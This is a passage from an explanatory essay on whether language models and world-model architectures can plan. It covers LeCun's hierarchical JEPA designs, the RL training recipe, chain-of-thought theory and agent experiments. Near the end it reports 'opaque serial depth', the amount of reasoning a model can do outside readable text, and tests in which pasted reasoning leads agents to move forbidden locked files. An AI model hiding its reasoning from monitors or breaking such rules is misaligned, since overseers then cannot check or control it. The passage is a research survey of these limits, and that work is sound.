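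### Planning at two levels

In the same talk, LeCun imagined sitting in his New York office and wanting to be in Paris the next day. He can't plan the trip as a series of ten-millisecond muscle movements, because a twelve-hour journey would contain more than four million of them and he doesn't know in advance how long he will wait for a taxi. At a coarser level, the plan has two steps, getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport becomes the goal of a finer plan, which starts with getting down to the street, and so on until the next step is as easy as standing up. A hierarchy saves computation and lets decisions wait until the necessary information is available.

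Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper with LeCun among its authors, turned this idea into equations and a working program. Suppose the upper level takes three steps and each covers four steps of the lower level. With capital letters for the upper level, the two problems are:

- **Upper level:** choose *A*₀, *A*₁ and *A*₂ to minimise ‖*S*₃ − *G*‖², where *S*ₖ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ₖ, *A*ₖ) and *G* is the goal.
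- **Lower level:** choose *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ to minimise ‖*E*(*s*₄) − *S*₁‖², where *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The double bars stand for the distance between two states. *S*₁ is the first state that the upper level predicts, and it becomes the lower level's subgoal. *E* is an encoder that translates a detailed lower-level state into the upper level's coarser terms, so the planner can compare the two.

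A hierarchy can save a planner work even when the search for subgoals is counted. Suppose a robot has twelve steps to take and four possible actions at each. A flat planner that tries everything compares 4¹² = 16,777,216 sequences. In a two-level planner, the upper level chooses among eight abstract actions at each of its three steps, so it compares 8³ = 512 plans. The lower level compares 4⁴ = 256 sequences for each of the three subgoals, or 768. The total is 1,280 sequences. If every sequence is predicted from scratch, the flat planner needs about 201 million predictions and the two-level planner needs 4,608. Before the robot's first move, the two-level planner needs to compare only the 512 upper-level plans and the 256 sequences for the first subgoal, or 768 in all.

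The two-level search tries fewer candidates because it solves the stretches separately, so their numbers add up instead of multiplying. A flat search through all 16.8 million sequences will find the best route, but a two-level search will miss it if the upper level picks a poor subgoal, and it may find no route at all if the subgoal is out of reach.

Practical planners try only some of the possible action sequences. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), the standard method for this kind of hierarchy starts with 25 to 800 sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces these rounds with a single pass through a trained network, which proposes several plans for the planner to choose from. This is close to LeCun's idea of training Mode 1 on the results of Mode 2.

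Subgoals also help planners that improve a sequence gradually. The footbridge may be in the opposite direction from the store, so the walker has to move away from the milk before she can get closer to it. A flat planner that measures its distance to the final goal would seem to be doing worse at first. Zhang and colleagues found that this distance can stall or rise even when an expert is carrying out the task. If the footbridge is the subgoal, every step towards it counts as progress.

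In both the 2022 design and the 2026 program, planning runs from the top down, and the lower level sends no signal upward when a subgoal is impossible. The machine acts, observes again, encodes the observation at every level and replans from the top. The fence can enter the upper level's state through this new observation, provided that the upper level's encoder hasn't discarded it as a detail. LeCun wrote in 2022 that optimising the actions at all levels together would be better. That would also be closer to the one-state reading, because a difficulty with the next step could change the route during the search.

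### Why the model doesn't predict pixels

LeCun's other main proposal concerns what the world model should predict. He asks his audience to imagine a video that pans across a lecture hall and then stops. A program could predict more seats and a wall, but not what the people in those seats look like. Training it to predict every pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict. When LeCun and colleagues trained networks this way about ten years ago, the predicted frames were blurry because the networks averaged over the possible outcomes.

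LeCun thinks text is easier to predict than video. A language model has a limited vocabulary, so it can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video.

His solution is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present, *x*, into a representation, and another does the same for the future, *y*. A predictor then tries to get from the first representation to the second:

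error = distance between Enc(*y*) and Pred(Enc(*x*), *a*, *z*)

The encoders can drop unpredictable details, such as leaves moving in the wind. But they could also give every input the same representation, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Training must therefore reward representations that preserve information about their inputs. It must also limit how much information *z* can carry, or the predictor could copy the answer from *z* without using the present input.

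This approach makes planning faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model of this type, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable model that generates pixels takes about four minutes. Sixteen seconds is still slow for a decision such as when to cross a road.

However, the parts of a scene that are easy to predict aren't always the ones that matter. Zhang and colleagues found that their training method failed on varied robot videos because the encoder represented the background, which hardly changes within a clip, but not the robot. They fixed this by also training the network to work out which action had led from one state to the next.

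Other researchers are pursuing world models through generated video or explicit 3D scenes. The disagreement over video may be narrower than LeCun's slogans suggest, since he said in Zurich that video generators usually predict in an abstract space and then turn those predictions into pixels.

### Fixed computation and missing data

LeCun's broadest objection to language models is that they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token. Byrnes raised the same objection in 2020. LeCun argues that searching for an answer is inherently more powerful than passing the input through a fixed number of layers. He regards chain of thought as a workaround, a trick to make the model produce more tokens, and says people reason internally, without words. But chain of thought does add computation, so his remaining objection is mainly to reasoning in text.

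In 2022 he also wrote that it was essentially impossible to give such models a goal while they were running. People now routinely give agents goals in plain language, so the claim is false in the ordinary sense of "goal", though it is true if a goal has to be a cost function that the machine minimises.

LeCun compares the text used to train a large language model, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, with the visual data a child receives. A child's two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about a byte per second over 16,000 waking hours, deliver about the same amount by the age of four. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce anything like human intelligence. The estimate is rough. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed ten bytes per second and less text, which gave the child fifty times as much data as the model. Both versions show that vision is a huge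 source of data, but not which abilities require that data. Planning a trip to Paris might need much less of it than catching a ball.

### Do errors compound?

The Harvard slides also contain LeCun's best-known argument against language models. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

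*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about a one in 23,000 chance. LeCun concluded that this could not be fixed without a major redesign. If he were right, long plans written by language models would be almost worthless.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token has the same risk of error, whatever came before it. Errors in text tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding can cause errors throughout a passage. Suppose one answer in twenty rests on a misunderstanding that makes a fifth of its tokens wrong, and the other nineteen have no errors. The average error rate per token is still 1%, but 95% of the answers are correct, however long they are. The risk also varies within an answer. If only ten of its 1,000 tokens involve a real decision, and each of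 those has a 1% risk of error, the answer has about a 90% chance of being correct.

The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected, but a model that writes a wrong step may notice it, say so and try again. Suppose that at each step, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability *e*, and one that is off track recovers with probability *r*. Over a long answer, the probability of being on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.2, that is about 95%, and making the answer even longer doesn't reduce it.

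LeCun could reply that an answer with a corrected mistake was never outside the set of correct answers. Then *e* should count only mistakes that the model can't recover from, and the chance of success is exactly (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ), where each factor is the chance of avoiding such a mistake at that step, given that the model has avoided them so far. This version is true by definition, but it no longer predicts failure, because the chance of success depends on how large the remaining risks are, and those have to be measured. They are probably larger for an agent that can delete files than for a model that only writes an answer, because the agent can't restore a deleted file by writing another sentence.

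AI systems have helped produce machine-verified proofs, which are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the argument because a single wrong step can ruin a proof. A proof checker can detect errors, so these proofs don't show that language models catch their own mistakes unaided. But adding a checker to a model is a much smaller change than the redesign LeCun had in mind.

Errors also compound in world models. Zhang and colleagues list this as a weakness of flat world models, which have to predict many small steps in a row. LeCun's remedy is to predict in larger steps and observe the world again after acting. An agent built on a language model can do both, by making a coarse plan and reading the result of each command. Compounding errors are therefore a good reason to use hierarchy and feedback, but not a reason to prefer LeCun's architecture to a language-model agent that uses both.

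### Can agents predict what their actions will do?

LeCun's more recent argument is about agents. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he said that almost no agentic systems could predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions was bad and possibly dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He told the writer Annelies Gamble that planning with these predictions is the only way to build a reliable agent (Gamble, *AI for the Real World*).

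He is right that most agents built on language models have no separate module for this, but his definition doesn't require one. Training text includes many commands followed by their output, recipes followed by their results, and chess moves followed by replies. A network that learns to predict this text learns, in part, what follows from actions. If someone describes a folder of files and asks the model what a command would do to it, the answer is a prediction of the next state, even if it is a poor one.

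LeCun's claim about "almost none" of today's systems is more plausible if it means that agents don't use such predictions when they choose what to do. An agent might be able to predict, when asked, that a command will erase a folder, but otherwise run the command without considering its effect. A researcher could test this by having an agent write down the expected result before each command, scoring the predictions for accuracy, and checking whether the agent drops commands that it expects to have bad results. This test would miss predictions that the network makes but doesn't write down. The claim needs evidence of this kind, and Brown University's report of the lecture contains none.

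His argument is stronger when it concerns the physical world. A written description of a cup near the edge of a table leaves out most of what determines whether the cup will fall, and a model trained mainly on text gets little of that missing information from other data.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun now acknowledges more of what language models can do, but his conclusion hasn't changed. The Harvard slides said language models were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools, among other things. In a September 2026 talk at ECCV, a computer vision conference, he accepted that AI can write code, do mathematics and win mathematical olympiads. He still advised the audience to stop working on language models, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese transcript. His case now rests mainly on robots, self-driving cars and how quickly people learn new tasks.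 French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that in July he called language models essentially useless for video and industrial sensor data.

By then LeCun had left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and co-founded a company to build the alternative. AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs aims to make systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. The company has raised over $1 billion. It plans to predict abstract representations of sensor data and use them to plan actions within guardrails, starting with uses such as industrial process control and robotics. At Brown, LeCun said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

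He also acknowledges a gap in his own programme. In 2022 he called hierarchical planning largely unsolved. He described the configurator as the most mysterious part of his design because he couldn't say how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. In the Zurich talk, posted in June 2026, he recommended hierarchical planning to new doctoral students as "completely open", and said that nobody knew how to do it or had proved that they did.

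*H-JEPA* appeared four months later and answers part of that question. Its upper levels learn their own abstract states and actions and produce subgoals by planning, so a programmer doesn't have to list them. It beat a flat planner in simulation. Someone still has to supply the final goal as an image, and each level looks ahead a fixed number of times further than the level below, whether or not the task divides neatly at those points. Zhang and colleagues leave control of a physical robot, goals given in words and steps of varying length to future work.

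## The case that scaled-up language models learn to plan

Agents built on language models already take their goals in words and don't need to be told how many levels a plan should have. Supporters of *scaling*, training larger models with more data and computing power, see no need for LeCun's separate modules. They expect a single network trained first on prediction and then on reward to learn whatever mixture of acting, predicting and planning its tasks require. If dividing a trip to Paris into stages helps a model finish its tasks, training should favour models that do so, without anyone having to work out how a configurator would divide the trip.

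Many people in the field assume that scaled-up language models learn to plan, without arguing for it. Byrnes remarks in *Foom & Doom 1* that many researchers who focus on language models will agree, when asked, that AI algorithms may still change in important ways, but then answer every other question about the future as if they expected no such change. The best argument for their view starts from how laboratories train the models.

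### The training recipe

Laboratories keep many details to themselves, but the main stages are common knowledge:

1. *Pretraining.* The network reads an enormous amount of text and computer code. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next.
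2. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The network trains in the same way on a much smaller set of good answers and worked tasks.
3. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Training then moves the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.
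4. *Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a software fault with a set of tests. It makes several attempts at each, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

A simple form of the update in the last stage is

change in weights ∝ Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) ∇ ln *p*(attempt *i*)

where *R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, *R̄* is the average reward, and ∇ ln *p* is the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more probable. If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update covers every token that the model wrote during an attempt, from its reasoning to its commands. Nobody marks which tokens were the plan.

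### How prediction and reward could teach planning

Suppose a story contains the words "She needed milk before six, but the bridge was shut, so she went back and took the". A network that had learned only which words tend to follow "took the" might give "footbridge" a probability of 1%. A network that tracked her purpose, the obstacle and the layout of the town might give it 50%, which would cut the loss on that token from 4.6 to 0.69. Recipes, letters and computer programs are also full of words that depend on what someone was trying to do. Pretraining therefore rewards a network for representing people's plans, even though plans are not part of the training objective.

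Predicting a planner isn't obviously the same as being one, but a language model's predictions also produce its behavior. When it predicts that "footbridge" comes next, that prediction makes it write "footbridge". Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says nothing like it happens in people. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to.

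Language models still resemble Byrnes's theory of the cortex, in which an action is a prediction that causes what it predicts. But in his theory, reward decides between "I'll turn left" and "I'll turn right", while in pretraining the only standard is what the writer put next. RLHF and RLVR then add reward to the training.

Another weakness of pretraining is that published text mostly records plans that worked. A textbook proof, for example, leaves out the failed approaches its author tried. The training data therefore contains many plans but fewer cases of someone comparing options and rejecting one. RLVR can make up for this because the model produces its own failed attempts during training.

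For example, suppose in one attempt out of ten, an agent works out what else a change to a program would affect before making the change. Attempts with this check succeed 60% of the time and the others 20%, so the average is 24%. Relative to that average, attempts with the check score +0.36 on average, and those without it −0.04. After many updates the check becomes routine, although no engineer asked for it.

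However, the method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change. On a long task, a single pass or fail at the end applies equally to the decisive step and to a pointless detour, so it takes many attempts to learn which steps helped. Training also reinforces any behaviour that passes. If the bridge were closed in every training task, the model could simply learn to always take the footbridge. Such fixed routines fail when tasks vary, which is why supporters of scaling care so much about diversity.

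### An agent repairs a program

This invented example is typical of what the training acts on. A shop shuts at six, but on summer evenings its website lists it as open until seven. The website's program comes with twelve tests, and the one for 6:30 on a July evening fails.

| Step | Text in the record | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The closing time in the settings may be wrong. Check that, then the code that reads the clock." | Plan |
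| 2 | A command to open the settings file | Action |
| 3 | Closing time: 18:00 | Result from the computer |
| 4 | "The setting is right. The server probably runs on universal time, an hour behind the shop in summer." | Revision after a surprise, then a prediction |
| 5 | A command to show the server's time zone | Action |
| 6 | Universal time | Result, as predicted |
| 7 | "Add an hour to the clock. All twelve tests should then pass." | Plan and prediction |
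| 8 | Commands to edit the program and run the tests | Action |
| 9 | Eleven pass. At 5:30 on a January afternoon, the site now says the shop is closed | Result, contrary to the prediction |
| 10 | "The extra hour is right only in summer. Convert to the shop's own time zone, which follows the clock changes." | Revision after a surprise |
| 11 | Commands to edit the program and run the tests | Action |
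| 12 | Twelve pass | Result from the computer |

The computer supplied steps 3, 6, 9 and 12. One network wrote everything else, with no separate planner or world model. If this were a training attempt, its success would reinforce all of the network's tokens together, including the wrong guess in step 1.

The record seems to satisfy the one-network reading, if written plans count. But it contains little planning in the narrow sense of comparing predicted consequences before acting. The agent tries one repair, sees it fail and tries another. A better planner would predict at step 7 that adding an hour breaks the winter case and converting the time zone doesn't, and make the conversion straight away. Both agents end with twelve passes and get the same reward. Training favours the better planner only if failed trials can lower the reward, for instance because the task has a step limit or a mistake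 can't be undone.

### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of scaling also appeal to history. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use increasing amounts of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Sutton's Dyna architecture had combined learning and planning almost thirty years earlier.

In 1997 a chess program with massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, a program that combined search with learning from self-play did the same in Go. Statistical speech recognition had already beaten programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision later dropped its hand-designed features. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first and then held the field back. Sutton advised researchers to stop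 building in "how we think we think".

LeCun's modules, with their costs and subgoals, could be another example of that mistake. But Sutton named learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. The chess program that won in 1997 planned using a search procedure that people had written by hand. Its win is consistent with the history of chess programs, which is evidence against filling a planner with human knowledge of chess, but not against hand-writing the search procedure. LeCun can cite the same lesson in support of a machine that learns its world model and searches through it.

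The lesson also leaves open which learning algorithm to scale. Byrnes agrees that brain-like AGI will be a scaled-up learning algorithm, but he denies that just any general one will do. In *Foom & Doom 1* he points to a 2020 comparison in which transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, improved along different curves as computing power grew. He expects the next kind of AI to follow yet another curve, and guesses that something like one consumer gaming chip could train it to human level. He offers the human cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists. That is a fair point about efficiency, but a less efficient algorithm may still reach the same abilities with more computing power. He needs a separate argument to show that language models can't.

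It isn't clear whether language models count as relying on computation or on human knowledge, the two approaches that the bitter lesson contrasts. Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. Rogers then asks whose knowledge is meant. A language model uses vast computing power, but it uses much of that power to absorb what people have written.

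Sutton himself became a critic of language models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in September 2025, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) lists his objections: they use computing power inefficiently, depend on human data that can't keep growing, lack true world models and can't learn continually. The objection about world models is that predicting what a person would write differs from predicting what would happen. The two predictions often match, because people write about what happens, but text that repeats a popular mistake is easy to predict and wrong about the world. An agent that runs commands can partly correct for this, because the computer's output doesn't depend on what people believe.

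Patel's response was that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it. The mathematics partly supports him. If writing one token counts as a complete task, with a reward of 1 for the token the human writer chose and 0 for any other, the average reinforcement-learning update is *p* × ∇ ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the human's token. The pretraining update, ∇ ln *p*, points in the same direction, but the reinforcement-learning update is tiny when *p* is tiny. Reward alone would therefore take practically for ever to teach a network to write English, and pretraining gives it a starting point from which it sometimes succeeds.

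Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. They also consider synthetic data a big mistake. If they are right, even a vast collection of artificial practice tasks cannot replace learning in the world where the agent will work.

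### Does the ability come from imitation?

Byrnes's separate argument about language models is that reward has added little to them. In *Foom & Doom 2* he asks why a model writes a particular token that forms part of a skilful plan. For the models of 2025, his answer is 99% "because" a person would write it in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with made-up odds that a model will produce a correct answer when someone asks for a difficult proof. The last column converts the odds into doublings:

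| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After RLHF | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the doublings. Byrnes concludes that the later stages mostly favour some of a pretrained model's existing patterns over others, and don't develop new ones from scratch.

Even if the guesses are right, doublings are a poor measure of planning. Many of the 156 doublings probably come from learning to write readable mathematics instead of random symbols. The last eight raise a model's success rate from one in a thousand attempts to almost one in three, and the model could develop a habit of testing and rejecting approaches almost entirely within those eight.

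Favouring existing patterns can also have a large effect over a long task. By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, an agent that chooses a good step 90% of the time completes fifty steps without a mistake in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99%, it does so in about 60%. The agent can improve this much just by choosing more reliably among the steps it already knows.

Byrnes concedes that his rule of thumb could fail if RLVR grows enough. A reader told him in 2026 that the debate should focus on this case, because the default path to more powerful AI is a pretrained model plus many diverse reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a practice world with tasks and rewards, such as a simulated office computer. The reader wanted some environments to require long conceptual reasoning. Byrnes still expects such systems to fall short.

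He also argues that imitation has limits. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* he writes that language models, unlike whole societies of people, can't really figure things out beyond the human distribution. In his view, billions of today's models, given thousands of years, could not invent language unless their training data already contained it.

Recent results in mathematics test a weaker version of this limit. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, singles out two. One is the first construction of a non-sofic group, which settles one of the most important questions in group theory. The other is a proof about how fast certain Ramsey numbers grow, which he had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.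 He argues that the models can prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. But he doesn't think they surpass every mathematician at everything, because, given their speed, they would then have produced far more results. He expected his assessment to become outdated quickly.

A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. If the ability to write new proofs comes from imitation, then imitation must include combining human methods in ways that people hadn't tried, which is a large part of what mathematicians do. But the results may not be a good predictor of how models do at other work, since few employers can check a year's decisions as easily as a program checks a proof.

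### Practice for every job

Patel is sceptical about diverse environments for a different reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he describes an industry that builds them to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that much of this preparation would be pointless if AI were close to learning as people do, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day need. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training programme for every such task.

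Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of separately for each user. A commenter suggested that training in enough diverse environments might produce agency, as pretraining produced common sense, so that an agent could enter an unfamiliar situation, take notes and work out what to do. This hope isn't far-fetched, since pretraining did produce broad abilities from a narrow objective. But Patel notes that pretraining improved along a smooth, well-measured curve and that no comparable public trend exists for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). He cites Toby Ord's estimate, based on charts of OpenAI's older o-series models, that reinforcement learning might need a million times more computing power to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next.

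In his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that AGI could come soon even if language models aren't enough to reach it. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one common form, the chance that a paradigm of age *a* survives at least *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, which gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same odds apply to sixteen years and about five years.

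Alexander adds that laboratories will have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects them to try existing proposals and continue from there. He therefore recommends extrapolating from current scaling in either case. That is reasonable for a rough forecast, though the dates depend on which past advances one counts. But it doesn't support the claim that language models learn to plan, because the next paradigm might well have a built-in planner.

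### Learning that lasts

Patel thinks language models lack *continual learning*, or lasting change from experience. Byrnes sets a strict standard for it in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. His examples are the human brain and DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing network, which permanently change their own connections or weights and become more competent the longer they run. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If a second network watched the Atari player improve over a million rounds of Breakout and then had its own weights frozen, it would have to reproduce that improvement using only its temporary internal activity, whereas the original changed its weights at every stage.

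*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that for most practical purposes a long input and a written memory can replace changes to the weights. Attempts to change the weights while the model is in use usually cause *catastrophic forgetting*, where new learning destroys old abilities, or make very little difference. One participant in the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* cites a method in between, from the company Sakana in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the language model. Byrnes finds the idea clever but doesn't count it as real continual learning.

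None of this stops a system from planning. If the walker forgot each day overnight, she could still think of the footbridge when she reached the fence and work out whether she would get to the store before six. But she would walk up to the same fence the next day. An agent can also plan around the closed bridge as long as the closure remains in its input, and it can save a note to avoid repeating the mistake.

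The lack of lasting learning would matter more when a plan depends on something that is hard to convey in notes. Byrnes expects language models to fail most often in private software projects with many interlocking quirks that appear nowhere on the internet. An agent that can't understand such a project well will also struggle to predict the effects of a change, so it will plan poorly.

Practice also matters for hierarchical planning, because after enough of it a person can treat "drive to the airport" as a single step. An agent with fixed weights gets its ready-made steps from training, and must work out any others in detail from its notes each time. Byrnes's favourite example of what language models can't do is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. That takes years of both planning and learning, so an agent could fail even if it planned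 well.

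## Does reasoning written out in words count as one thought process?

The agent that repaired the shop's website wrote a plan, ran a command, compared the result with its expectation and changed the plan. The reader whose question led Byrnes to delete his sentence had this kind of agent in mind. On the one-system reading, the agent qualifies if it sometimes compares options before acting, because the network, its written record and the computer that runs the commands then together do everything on Byrnes's list.

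The one-network reading is harder to satisfy. A single network writes both the plan and the command, but the plan must also help produce the command. The written record would look the same if the network chose its commands in some other way and wrote plausible plans beside them. The one-state reading is harder still, because text isn't an internal state. Whether a system satisfies that reading depends on what happens inside the network when it reads its own words back.

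### What passes from one token to the next

A transformer reuses earlier computation when it processes a new token. Each layer computes a latent state for the current token, and the network stores information from these states. For the next token, each layer uses a mechanism called *attention* to retrieve information stored for all the earlier ones. If a plan contains the word "footbridge", the information stored for that word may include not only its dictionary meaning but also that the bridge is shut and that the shop closes at six. Later steps in the plan can then use this information.

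*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of reasoning written out in words. A layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. In a network with 40 layers, a conclusion that first appears at layer 30 is available to later tokens only from layer 31 upwards, which leaves ten layers to use it. The network doesn't store the output of its top layer. To process a result through all 40 layers again, it has to write a token. A token chosen from 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17, while a latent state consists of thousands of numbers.

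On the other hand, the weights and the text so far completely determine the stored states, apart from rounding, so a second copy of the network could rebuild them by reading the same text. A written plan loses detail, but the network that wrote it also reads it and will make the same associations.

### How much thinking fits into one pass

The theoretical case for written reasoning starts from the fact that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *TC⁰* is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant however long the input gets, whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and whose gates can count how many of their inputs are on. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers in this class when they answer immediately.

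Suppose someone shuffles five cups, and each move can put them in any order. It is easy to work out where the cups end up after *n* moves by writing down their order after each move. Most theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can find the final order for every *n*.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much written steps add:

| Written steps, for an input of *n* tokens | What transformers can solve |
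|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | At most the problems that need memory in proportion to log *n*, so perhaps slightly more |
| In proportion to *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the last two rows, they showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each written token records one step of the machine, so imitating *t* steps takes *t* tokens. Attention looks up what the machine last wrote at its current position. Feng and colleagues had earlier shown the benefit for one problem in modular arithmetic, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) established a similar result for networks that calculate with a fixed number of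 digits.

Researchers widely believe, but haven't proved, that the cups problem and similar ones lie outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal let the numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text, and their positive results use an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network design. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

We also can't infer much about any particular length from a limit on growth. A network can combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, halving the number of shuffles in each round. A thousand shuffles then take ten rounds, which might well fit into several dozen layers. Written steps matter more for problems that can't be split up this way, and planning is probably one of them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner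 and Shah, 2026) cites an old result about planning in worlds where each action has known odds of leading to each next state. Under common conjectures, no circuit of low depth can solve this problem in general.

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues at Google DeepMind also calculated the limit for real models. *Opaque serial depth* is the longest chain of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, it is at most 11,662 operations at the maximum input length. Doubling the input length adds only 20 operations. If the model writes a thousand tokens first, the whole chain can be up to a thousand times longer, but it has to pass through those tokens.

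Tests on trained models roughly agree. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped on tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial and not on tasks in TC⁰. But a model may need many written words to make up for having fewer layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer needs about *k* written tokens to follow a trail of *k* references through a text, unless the layer is extremely wide.

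### Does the written reasoning steer the action?

A model may not use the steps it writes, even if it could. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this in *Computation, Not Memory* by giving two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a task in which the facts change. An agent has to move unlocked files into an archive and must never touch a locked one. Occasionally, a background job switches one file's lock and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The whole history stays in the input, so the agent can always work out which files are locked.

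When Qwen3-8B had to give commands without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, the rate was about 2%. Over eight turns, deleting the reasoning after each turn made hardly any difference, so the benefit came mostly from reasoning just before each command rather than from keeping earlier reasoning. But over sixteen turns, keeping the earlier reasoning cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

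Mouseli and Moayedi then fixed the history and varied what stood between it and the command:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts on a locked file | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts on a locked file |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| The model's reasoning from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of every lock | 32% | 16% |
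| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots show that extra tokens alone don't help. The table of locks is the more surprising case, because it gave the models the right facts and they still often broke the rule. Their own reasoning must have supplied something besides facts, probably a conclusion about what to do. (The 82% comes from only 28 attempts.)

Bounded depth can't explain these results, because tracking a lock that flips requires working out whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a TC⁰ circuit can do that. One pass would have been enough in principle, but these networks hadn't learned to track the lock reliably that way.

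The best evidence that the reasoning drives the action comes from swapping the reasoning written for two nearly identical histories. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked at the start, and had Qwen3-8B reason about each. With the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, the model moved the locked file in none of the 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked version pasted in instead, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, although the history showed that this was forbidden. For files whose lock status had since changed, Qwen3-8B again did what the pasted reasoning implied, but a swap barely affected Qwen3.5-9B.

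Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found the same dependence in a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They took part of the reasoning from one situation and pasted it into another that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the pasted reasoning a probability of 60–67%, and its original move 13–17%. Adding one sentence claiming that the second-best move was correct always changed the model's choice if it had given its preferred move a probability below 70%. If that probability was 95% or more, the sentence still changed the choice in 62.5% of cases.

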